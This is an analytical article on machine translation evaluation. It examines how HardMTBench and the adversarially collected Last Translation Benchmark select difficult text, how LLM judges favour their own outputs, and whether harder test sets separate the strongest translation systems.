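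Predicted diversity did almost as well as real diversity (79% against 77%). WMT could therefore try selecting texts for predicted diversity when it first collects them, instead of waiting for the translations.

Difficult segments also cost more to evaluate, because annotators tended to spend longer on segments where systems had worse metric scores (a correlation of 0.33). The same budget therefore covers fewer difficult segments than ordinary ones, which reduces the benefit of any method that selects for difficulty.

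Diversity sampling has its own bias, because translations can differ in wording without differing in quality. Several excellent translations of an idiom may share few characters, so they count as diverse under chrF, and annotators spend time on a segment that doesn't separate the systems. The method also drops segments on which all the systems make the same mistake, because the outputs look alike. This does little harm to the ranking, since those segments don't separate the systems either, but it hides a shared weakness.

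Weak systems can also determine which segments people score. If three of 18 systems produce output in the wrong language, 48 of the 153 pairwise comparisons include at least one of them. A segment may then look diverse because of those three, even if the other 15 translations match almost word for word. Organisers could avoid this by calculating diversity among only the strongest systems, if they can identify those systems before people score anything.

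### How HardMTBench chose 10,000 pairs

Li and colleagues used a language model to choose difficult text for HardMTBench. They started with 108,554 pairs of Chinese and English texts, each labelled with one of 17 subjects, and narrowed them down in three stages:

| Step | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Original collection | 108,554 |
| Remove shopping, dining, travel and emotional topics | 84,648 |
| Remove template text and texts of unusual length | 84,566 |
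| Remove pairs that the model rates as out of scope or badly translated | 79,792 |
| Keep the hardest pairs in each of 12 domains | 10,000 |

In the second stage, Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned every pair to a domain, such as finance, law or history, and listed its technical terms with their translations. It also gave three scores from 0 to 100, for how much specialist knowledge the text contains (D), how hard it is to translate (F) and how correct the reference is. A pair whose reference scored below 70 was out. The hardness score is

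H = 0.4D + 0.4F + 0.2T

where T measures how densely the terms occur. For n terms in a Chinese text of L characters,

T = 50n / (L / 100), with a maximum of 100

and texts shorter than 100 characters count as having 100.

Suppose that a text has 250 Chinese characters and three terms, and that Gemini gives it 80 for knowledge and 60 for difficulty. Then T = 150 / 2.5 = 60, and

H = 0.4 × 80 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.2 × 60 = 68

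With five terms instead of three, T would reach its maximum and H would be 76.

Whether an H of 68 is high enough depends on the domain. Each domain has a quota of 833 or 834 pairs, filled from the highest H downwards, with at least ten pairs from each subfield where enough exist. The chosen sports texts have an average H of 61.8, so a sports text with 68 would probably be chosen. A science and technology text with the same score probably wouldn't, because the average there is 82.0. The quotas keep a few technical domains from filling most of the test, but leave its hardness varying considerably between domains.

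The term score, T, hardly varies within the finished test. The 10,000 pairs average 66.9 for D, 64.7 for F and 72.5 for H, which implies an average T of about 99. A text of average length (186.5 characters) needs only four terms to reach the maximum T. T therefore helped to keep out texts with few terms, but it doesn't show which of the chosen texts are harder.

To check the result, Li and colleagues drew 50 pairs from each domain, 600 in total, and had at least two bilingual annotators rate each pair. The domain label was right for 96% and the reference was adequate for 95%, which suggests that about 500 of the 10,000 references are inadequate. The paper also reports 90% agreement with the difficulty labels. But the annotators answered five questions that covered whether a pair needs specialist knowledge, not how hard it is to translate, so it is unclear what the 90% refers to.

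There are other reasons to doubt that H measures difficulty well. In the tests by Proietti and colleagues, ratings from GPT-4o and Command A predicted difficulty less well than text length did. Gemini 3.1 Pro may do better, because it is a much newer model and was given the reference translation. On HardMTBench, average GEMBA-DA scores fall steeply once H exceeds 80. But about 79% of the test lies below 80, and there the scores are slightly lower for texts with an H between 50 and 70 than for those between 70 and 80.

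Gemini 3.1 Pro helped build the test and was also one of its 22 entries. If Gemini misinterprets a legal term, it may miss the difficulty and rate the text as easy. It may also mark a correct reference as wrong, in which case the pair is dropped. Both errors would remove texts that Gemini translates badly, which would favour it over the other entries. But if Gemini correctly rates the texts it translates badly as hard, the selection works against it. Li and colleagues don't report which effect is larger. Repeating the second stage with a model from another developer and comparing the two rankings would show this.

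The two translation directions share one hardness score, although a Chinese historical title may be hard to translate into English and easy to translate back. The material comes from Chinese sources, so the English texts are presumably translations. If so, the English-to-Chinese half uses translated text as its source, a weakness FLORES-200 has from Chinese to English.

### Adversarial collection: the Last Translation Benchmark

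In adversarial collection, people look for text that defeats current systems. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) used this method for the Last Translation Benchmark, whose first version has 3,456 examples in 109 languages, collected between May and September 2026. Contributors who had at least ten examples accepted could become co-authors. To submit one, a contributor goes through these steps on a website:

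1. Choose two languages and enter a source, usually a short text but sometimes an image, a recording or a video.
2. Write a correct translation.
3. Have up to ten systems translate the source, and look for mistakes.
4. Write one or more verification rules, which are pass-or-fail conditions that any good translation of this source must meet.
5. Have Gemini 3.1 Pro check every translation against every rule.
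6. Submit the example if the contributor's own translation passes and at most two of the ten systems pass all the rules.

Another contributor fluent in the languages then approves the example or returns it with comments. This reviewer checks that an expert translator could pass the rules with the same information and that the mistakes would matter to a reader.

One example is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", for translation into Czech. The rule forbids the feminine word for nurse, because two people who share a men's record are both men. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used it. Another source text is an Italian question about how to say "formaggio" in English. The rule requires "formaggio" to stay in Italian, because translating it puts the answer in the question. Most systems translated it.

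An LLM judge without the rule might miss the nurses' sex for the same reason the translating model did. The rule specifies what to look for, so a model can check a translation that it could not have produced. Rules also make the score easy to interpret, because it is the percentage of examples on which a system meets every condition. But a translation can pass and still contain errors that no rule covers.

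Contributors made ten attempts on average for each valid example, at a cost of about 12 cents in model fees. They wrote 1.8 rules per example on average. The researchers also asked language models to write rules, but the models' rules were usually too general or missed the main difficulty.

### Bias against the systems on the website

Requiring at least eight of ten systems to fail each example puts those ten at a disadvantage against other systems. Suppose eleven equally good systems each have an independent 30% chance of passing any example, and contributors see only ten of them. On the examples that at most two of the ten pass, the ten have an average pass rate of 15%. The eleventh still passes 30%, so it appears twice as good.

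The real effect is probably smaller, because systems share many weaknesses, so a ninth system will often fail an example that eight others fail. Zouhar and colleagues also tested 19 models that contributors had never seen, and all of them failed most of the examples. But comparing a model from the website with one that was never on it is still biased against the website model.

The rule also affects how well the examples rank the ten systems. An example that two systems pass separates 16 of the 45 pairs of systems, while an example that none pass doesn't separate any. The benchmark is meant to last for years, so examples that no system passes today may become useful as systems improve. For current comparisons, the researchers selected 911 text examples for high difficulty, diverse translations and a balance of language pairs.

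As with HardMTBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro was both a judge and one of the models tested. Zouhar and colleagues estimated self-bias by comparing the rank each model gave its own translations with the average rank other models gave them. When six models scored translations from 0 to 100 without rules, five ranked themselves too high, by 10% to 28% of the length of the ranking. With rules, this fell to 4% to 9%. Gemini was the exception and ranked itself about 9% too low with rules. If it underrated its own translations as much on the website, contributors may have submitted some examples that Gemini had translated correctly.

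The contributors' languages and interests determine what the benchmark covers. It has 299 examples with Telugu and 288 with Chinese, and 73% of all examples are translations into English. The most common difficulties are metaphors, words with several meanings and cultural references. Contributors also had an incentive to write trick examples. In one, the system must translate an English sentence written without vowels into German without vowels. A person can do this, but few users will ask for it, so the pass rate doesn't estimate how often a system fails in ordinary use.

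Some examples can be reused in other languages. The researchers took 100 examples and had a language model adapt the rules and correct translation of each for five new target languages. Automatic checks kept 48% of the results, and human reviewers accepted 64% of those, or about 31% overall. Difficulties in the source, such as a Hindi idiom, usually carried over, but difficulties in the target language often didn't. For example, a rule about grammatical gender doesn't apply in Persian, which has no grammatical gender.

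The website remains open, and the organisers plan to replace the ten systems as better ones appear, so that new examples stay difficult. Each release will then be biased against a different group of systems. A model may score higher on the second release than on the first because it has improved or because contributors have stopped selecting examples against it.

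## Do harder test sets separate the best systems?

Harder text spreads out the scores of all systems more reliably than it spreads out the scores of the best ones. From Chinese to English, HardMTBench doubles the range of scores, but its ten best systems score almost as close together as the ten best on FLORES-200. From English to Chinese, the best systems' scores do spread out. The top two systems are ten points apart on the Last Translation Benchmark, whose examples people submitted because most systems failed them.

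### The full range and the ten best

The table compares the GEMBA-DA scores that Li and colleagues published for the same 22 entries on three tests. The last column comes from sorting the scores separately for each test.

| Direction | Test | Range, all 22 | Range, ten best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | FLORES-200 | 7.87 | 1.34 |
| Chinese to English | HardMTBench | 15.74 | 1.75 |
| English to Chinese | FLORES-200 | 8.37 | 0.80 |
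| English to Chinese | WMT25 | 16.18 | 0.98 |
| English to Chinese | HardMTBench | 14.37 | 3.07 |

For translation into English, the full range of scores grew by 7.87 points, but the gap between first and tenth place grew by only 0.41, so about 95% of the extra range lies below tenth place. Gemma4-E2B, a very small model run without reasoning, came last on both tests, and its score fell from 87.26 to 75.67. For translation into Chinese, the gap between first and tenth place accounts for 2.27 of the 6 extra points.

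The full range of scores mostly reflects the weak systems, so it is a poor guide for choosing a test for strong systems. WMT25 has the widest full range into Chinese, but its ten best systems are almost as close together as on FLORES-200. HardMTBench has a narrower full range, but its ten best systems are three times as far apart.

HardMTBench appears to separate the best systems better when scored with xCOMET. The top ten into English span 4.34 points, compared with 0.95 on FLORES-200. But most of that spread comes from two of Tencent's own translation models, Hy-MT2-30B-A3B and Hy-MT2-7B, and the next ten entries are within 1.10 points of one another. The average xCOMET score also falls from 96.16 on FLORES-200 to 63.52 on HardMTBench, while the GEMBA-DA average falls only from 92.66 to 86.75. Li and colleagues attribute the xCOMET drop to how the metric behaves on text unlike its training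 data.

They also counted how often the expected translation of a technical term appeared in the output. Scores on this measure range even more widely, from 39.50% to 64.52%, but the top systems again score close together, with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all at around 64%. Only exact matches count, so some of the missing 36% may be correct synonyms.

### Following the same ten systems

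The ten leaders on FLORES-200 into English span 1.34 points on that test and 3.58 on HardMTBench, but this comparison favours HardMTBench because the ten were chosen by their FLORES-200 scores. That choice leaves out entries that did badly on FLORES-200 but not those that did badly on HardMTBench. Gemma4-26B-A4B without reasoning, for example, came tenth on FLORES-200 and 15th on HardMTBench. The other nine span 2.14 points on HardMTBench.

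Choosing the ten best systems for translation into English by their HardMTBench scores gives the opposite result. Their scores span 1.75 points on HardMTBench and 1.88 on FLORES-200, so the easier test seems to separate them slightly better.

A fairer method is to select the systems by their scores on a third test. The ten systems that score highest on WMT25 span 1.68 points on FLORES-200 and 2.80 on HardMTBench when translating into English. Into Chinese, they span 1.25 and 4.25 points. By this comparison, HardMTBench spreads strong systems 1.7 times as widely as FLORES-200 into English and 3.4 times as widely into Chinese.

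### Harder text or more text?

A wider spread of scores improves a ranking only if it grows faster than the noise. The next table shows how many of the 45 pairs of systems among each test's ten best differ significantly. The counts use the same assumed standard deviations of segment differences as before, 8 points on FLORES-200 and 16 on HardMTBench. The last column shows the count for HardMTBench if it had only as many segments as FLORES-200.

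| Direction | FLORES-200 | HardMTBench | HardMTBench with 1,012 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 21 | 30 | 7 |
| English to Chinese | 13 | 40 | 24 |

HardMTBench separates more pairs of its top systems than FLORES-200 does for translation into English because it has ten times as many segments. With as many segments as FLORES-200, it would separate fewer pairs. Even if its segment differences varied no more than those on FLORES-200, it would separate 22 pairs at that size, about the same as FLORES-200. For translation into Chinese, harder text helps separate the top systems at either size. The counts don't correct for multiple comparisons, and the true standard deviations are unknown.

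Difficulty and size are partly interchangeable. The gap between two systems' averages is proportional to p, the share of segments on which they differ. Its standard error is roughly proportional to √(p / N), so

gap / standard error ∝ √(p × N)

Raising p by half therefore helps as much as increasing the number of segments by half, as long as the differences on the extra segments are of the same kind.

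To measure how much harder recent contest texts have become, Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere had people check one system's translations of the WMT24 and WMT26 test sets in nine languages. On average, 15.8% of the WMT24 segments and 24.0% of the WMT26 segments had at least one major error. If systems differ mainly on such segments, p has grown by about 52%, which would improve the ratio of gap to noise by a factor of about 1.23. This gain is useful but small compared with what is needed to separate neighbouring leaders.

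The change also varied by language. The share rose from 22.9% to 37.1% in German but fell from 29.9% to 19.3% in Korean. The two evaluations took place in different months with slightly different annotators, so part of the change may come from stricter or more lenient marking.

### The hardest segments

HardMTBench itself contains text of varying difficulty. Li and colleagues divided its segments by hardness score and the 22 entries into three tiers by overall GEMBA-DA score:

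| Tier | Hardness 55–60 | Hardness 85–90 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top seven | 91.4 | 86.0 | 5.4 |
| Middle eight | 89.1 | 80.0 | 9.1 |
| Bottom seven | 81.4 | 63.0 | 18.4 |

Weaker tiers lose more on harder text, but tier averages don't show the gaps among the top seven entries. Those seven average between 90.96 and 92.03 over the whole benchmark and come from only four models.

In the hardest group, with hardness scores from 90 to 100, the 22 entries span 30.9 points, compared with 11.3 points for hardness 70 to 80. But the hardest group has only about 80 items, probably 40 text pairs used in both directions. With a standard deviation of 16 points, the standard error of a gap would be 1.8 points, so two leading systems would have to differ by at least 3.5 points to be distinguished. Li and colleagues found those 40 or so pairs in a collection of 108,554. At that rate, a test with 1,000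 such pairs would require a collection of about 2.7 million.

The subjects also differ greatly in difficulty. Averaged over all systems and both directions, the score was 92.04 for finance and 91.92 for law, close to the FLORES-200 averages, but 75.67 for history. Names, old official titles and classical language make the history texts hard. A bank choosing a translation system may therefore learn little from the history texts, the hardest part of the benchmark.

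Other hard sets also separate strong systems from weak ones. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, has a hard subset on which scores range from 0.40 for Nemotron 3 Super to 0.82 for GPT-5.5. The most difficult items depend on what a text implies but doesn't state. On the very hardest, where the average model scores below 0.5, the strongest scores at least 0.83. A model can therefore do well on these items, but a wide gap between the best model and the average one doesn't show that the best two are far apart.

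A few very hard passages can produce large score gaps between systems without ranking them consistently. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT on 20 passages from two works by the ancient Greek physician Galen, using an MQM-based score from 0 to 100. On the easier work, most scores were above 90. On one passage from the harder work, Gemini scored 65.8, Claude 21.8 and ChatGPT 0.0. On another, Claude was best with 54.2 and Gemini worst with 25.2.

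### Newer models on the same tests

Tencent's *Hy-MT3* tested newer models, including GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi-K3.1-Pro. The table gives the ranges of their scores across 38 entries, or 34 for WildMTBench. WildMTBench is a set of 5,000 real-world texts, which Tencent scored only with TransRubric. The FLORES-200 row covers Chinese paired with 32 other languages.

| Test | GEMBA, all | GEMBA, ten best | TransRubric, all | TransRubric, ten best |
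|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200 | 15.34 | 1.43 | 19.80 | 2.70 |
| HardMTBench | 18.64 | 1.55 | 26.62 | 3.58 |
| WMT26 | 31.72 | 2.87 | 41.09 | 6.94 |
| WildMTBench | – | – | 17.31 | 3.81 |

The leaders' GEMBA scores are hardly further apart on HardMTBench than on FLORES-200. They are about twice as far apart on WMT26, but it covers 20 language pairs and some models are much weaker in some languages than in others, so the wider spread may come from the choice of languages as much as from harder text. The leaders' TransRubric scores are about as far apart on real-world text as on HardMTBench.

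Changing the judge separated the best systems more than changing the test did. On the same HardMTBench translations, the scores of the ten best systems span 1.55 points with GEMBA and 3.58 with TransRubric. The wider spread doesn't mean TransRubric is more accurate, and TransRubric may favour DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which is one of its two judges.

The best GEMBA score on HardMTBench has also risen very little. GPT-5.5 led in May 2026 with an average of 92.03, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro led in November with 92.30. Several models that appear in both studies score about 0.3 points lower in the second, so the real gain is perhaps 0.6 points. The best systems may already be approaching a ceiling on HardMTBench, or GEMBA may no longer detect their improvements.

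### Results on the Last Translation Benchmark

Zouhar and colleagues ran 29 models on the 911 text examples in the evaluation set of the Last Translation Benchmark. The table gives the pass rates with Qwen 3.7 Plus as the verifier, the model that checks the rules. It also gives the average scores from Qwen 3.7 Plus when it judged the same translations without the rules.

| Translator | Passes all rules | Judge's score | On the submission website? |
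|---|---|---|---|
| Human contributor | 99.8% | 81.7 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.9% | 87.2 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.8% | 89.7 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 88.5 | No |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14.9% | 82.8 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14.7% | 88.1 | No |
| Kimi K3 | 13.6% | 86.0 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.9% | 84.9 | Yes |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 12.6% | 91.6 | No |

The judge scores the top three models within 2.5 points of one another without rules, and more than 22 points apart with them. Gemini moves from last of the three to first when the rules are added. The texts and translations are the same in both cases, so most of the difference comes from the rules.

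The lead of Gemini 3.1 Pro over GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be sampling noise. For two pass rates measured on 911 examples, treated as independent, the standard error of the gap is

√((0.419 × 0.581 + 0.318 × 0.682) / 911) = 0.0225

or 2.25 percentage points. The lead of 10.1 points is about 4.5 standard errors. If the two models tend to pass the same examples, a paired calculation would give an even smaller standard error. No pair of neighbours near the top of FLORES-200 comes close to this.

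The choice of verifier changes the size of the lead but not the order of the top three systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first, GPT-5.6 Sol second and GPT-5.6 Luna third with all six verifiers that Zouhar and colleagues tried. Gemini's lead over Sol ranged from 5.8 points with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini as the verifier to 11.2 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro itself. Verifiers could be slightly biased toward related models, although another Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, gave a lead of only 7.3 points.

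The bottom ten models show a floor effect, with each passing between 0.9% and 2.3% of the 911 examples (about 8 to 21). At pass rates near 2%, two models must differ by about 1.3 points for the difference to be statistically significant, so most of these ten can't be ranked against each other. NLLB, a small translation model from 2022, passes 2.0%, Google Translate passes 1.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5 passes 1.4%. The rules help separate strong systems, but the judge separates weak ones like these better without rules, giving the same three 48.6, 66.0 and 73.0.

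Part of NLLB's advantage may come from the bias against systems on the submission website, which included Google Translate and Claude Haiku 4.5 but not NLLB. At most two of the ten website models could pass an accepted example, so their average pass rate can't be much above 20%, however good they are. It is 12.7%. Gemini's pass rate of 41.9% is therefore not an estimate of how often it translates difficult text correctly.

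The limit has less effect on comparisons between the top systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol were both on the website, although one may have been there longer than the other. GPT-5.6 Luna wasn't, which should have helped it, so Sol's 12.5-point lead over Luna probably understates the real gap. The table doesn't include two newer models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

### Do people agree with the rules?

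Zouhar and colleagues had 22 bilingual annotators score translations of 317 examples in 19 language pairs, then compared the human ranking with the automatic ones. Tau-b, averaged over the models or metrics of each kind, was 0.905 for the rules, 0.349 for the judges without rules and 0.162 for the traditional metrics.

These figures cover only seven translators, one of them the human contributor. Seven translators make 21 pairs, and a tau-b of 0.905 means that exactly one pair changed order, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. The contributor's translation also had to pass the rules before the website accepted the example, so putting it first was hardly a test of the method. Leaving it out gives the following, calculated from the published scores:

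| Method | All seven translators | Six machine systems |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.905 | 0.867 |
| Judges without rules | 0.349 | 0.600 |
| Metrics that use a reference | 0.801 | 0.720 |
| Metrics without a reference | −0.796 | −0.714 |

The judges agree with people much more when they rank only machine systems, because much of their disagreement comes from scoring the human translations too low. The average of 0.162 for traditional metrics combines two opposite results. COMET, MetricX and chrF with references agree fairly well with people, while the two quality estimation metrics rank the systems in almost the reverse order. Both put Google Translate first of the six, although people put it last.

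Nobody scored GPT-5.6 Sol in this evaluation. The six machine systems range from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Google Translate, so the high agreement mainly shows that rules can rank systems of very different quality. Five of the six judges without rules rate Sol's translations above Gemini's. People haven't yet settled whether those judges or the rules rank the top two correctly.

The rules also influence human scores. Before seeing them, annotators gave the contributors' translations 81.4 and Gemini's 77.0. With the rules in view, the same annotators gave them 90.8 and 68.1, so the gap grew from 4.4 points to 22.7. The annotators may have missed the errors at first, or they may have noticed them but thought them unimportant until they read the rules. The first scores are closer to how a reader without the rules would experience the translations, while the second are a better measure of the risk to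 a reader who acts on a mistranslation without noticing it.

The average scores also show that rules reduce a judge's preference for its own work. Without rules, Qwen 3.7 Plus gives its own translations the highest average of all 29 models, while the other five judges place them between second and seventh. With rules, it ranks itself eighth, and the other verifiers place it seventh or eighth. A judge has much less opportunity to reward a familiar style when it must check something specific, such as whether a particular word is masculine.

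The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are harder to interpret. It ranks its own translations slightly too low, even without rules, by the researchers' measure, which compares rankings example by example. But it appears to favour itself when scores are averaged. It gives itself an average of 95.4, almost eight points more than it gives GPT-5.6 Sol, while the other five judges all score Sol higher. Many tied scores on single examples might explain the discrepancy.

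### Does difficult text matter in ordinary use?

Zouhar and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test rather than an estimate of typical translation quality. Translations of ordinary contest text score much closer to the ceiling. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), three expert linguists scored each of 600 English-to-Russian translations from WMT24 and WMT25, with an average of 9.30 out of 10.

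The models can usually produce the right translations for the benchmark, but they don't notice the difficulty on their own. When Zouhar and colleagues put the human-written rules into the translation prompt, the average pass rate of the models they tested rose from 7.2% to 89.8%. With rules that the models wrote themselves, it reached only 12.9%. A user who adds a sentence of explanation may therefore avoid an error that the benchmark counts. Most users won't add one, because they can't read the translation or don't know that the source sentence is ambiguous.

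The case for testing on difficult text is that rare, serious errors may matter more to users than the average score. Zouhar and colleagues point out that the public still considers machine translation unreliable despite its high scores, possibly because one critical failure is enough to break trust. If system A makes a serious error in 1% of segments and system B in 2%, and each error lowers a segment's score by 50 points, their averages differ by only half a point. But a 50-segment document has a 61% chance of having no serious errors with A and a 36% chance with B.

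This argument supports measuring serious errors, but a hard test alone can't show how often users will meet them. If a share q of ordinary segments contains a certain kind of difficulty, and a system fails on a share f of those, then

errors per ordinary segment = q × f

A hard test set estimates f, the failure rate on hard segments, but q, the share of segments that are hard, has to be estimated from ordinary text. If one segment in 200 were as difficult as the examples in the Last Translation Benchmark, failure rates of 58.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol would mean 2.9 and 3.4 errors per thousand segments. A ten-point lead on the benchmark would then mean one fewer error in about 2,000 segments. This calculation also treats the measured f as accurate, although the selection of examples has distorted it.

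Rankings on hard and ordinary text may still agree. Scored by TransRubric, the ten best entries on the real-world texts of WildMTBench keep much the same order on HardMTBench, with a Spearman correlation of 0.84 and 8 of the 45 pairs swapped. The same two models judged both tests, so a shared bias may account for some of the agreement. The main exception is Tencent's own Hy-MT3-30B-A3B, which falls from seventh of the ten on real-world text to last on HardMTBench. Its developers suggest that larger models can store more of the specialist knowledge that the hard texts require. A company that translates everyday messages could therefore reject a suitable small model because it scored poorly on specialist subjects such as medieval history.

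Evaluators can also count serious failures on ordinary text. On WildMTBench, 7.4% of translations by the older Hy-MT2-30B-A3B scored below 60, compared with 2.2% for Hy-MT3-30B-A3B. The average scores, 83.62 and 91.30, make the change look much smaller. Separating systems with similar failure rates this way requires many texts. If two leading systems failed on 2.2% and 1.5% of texts, the gap would be 2.6 standard errors with 5,000 texts, but only 1.2 with 1,000.
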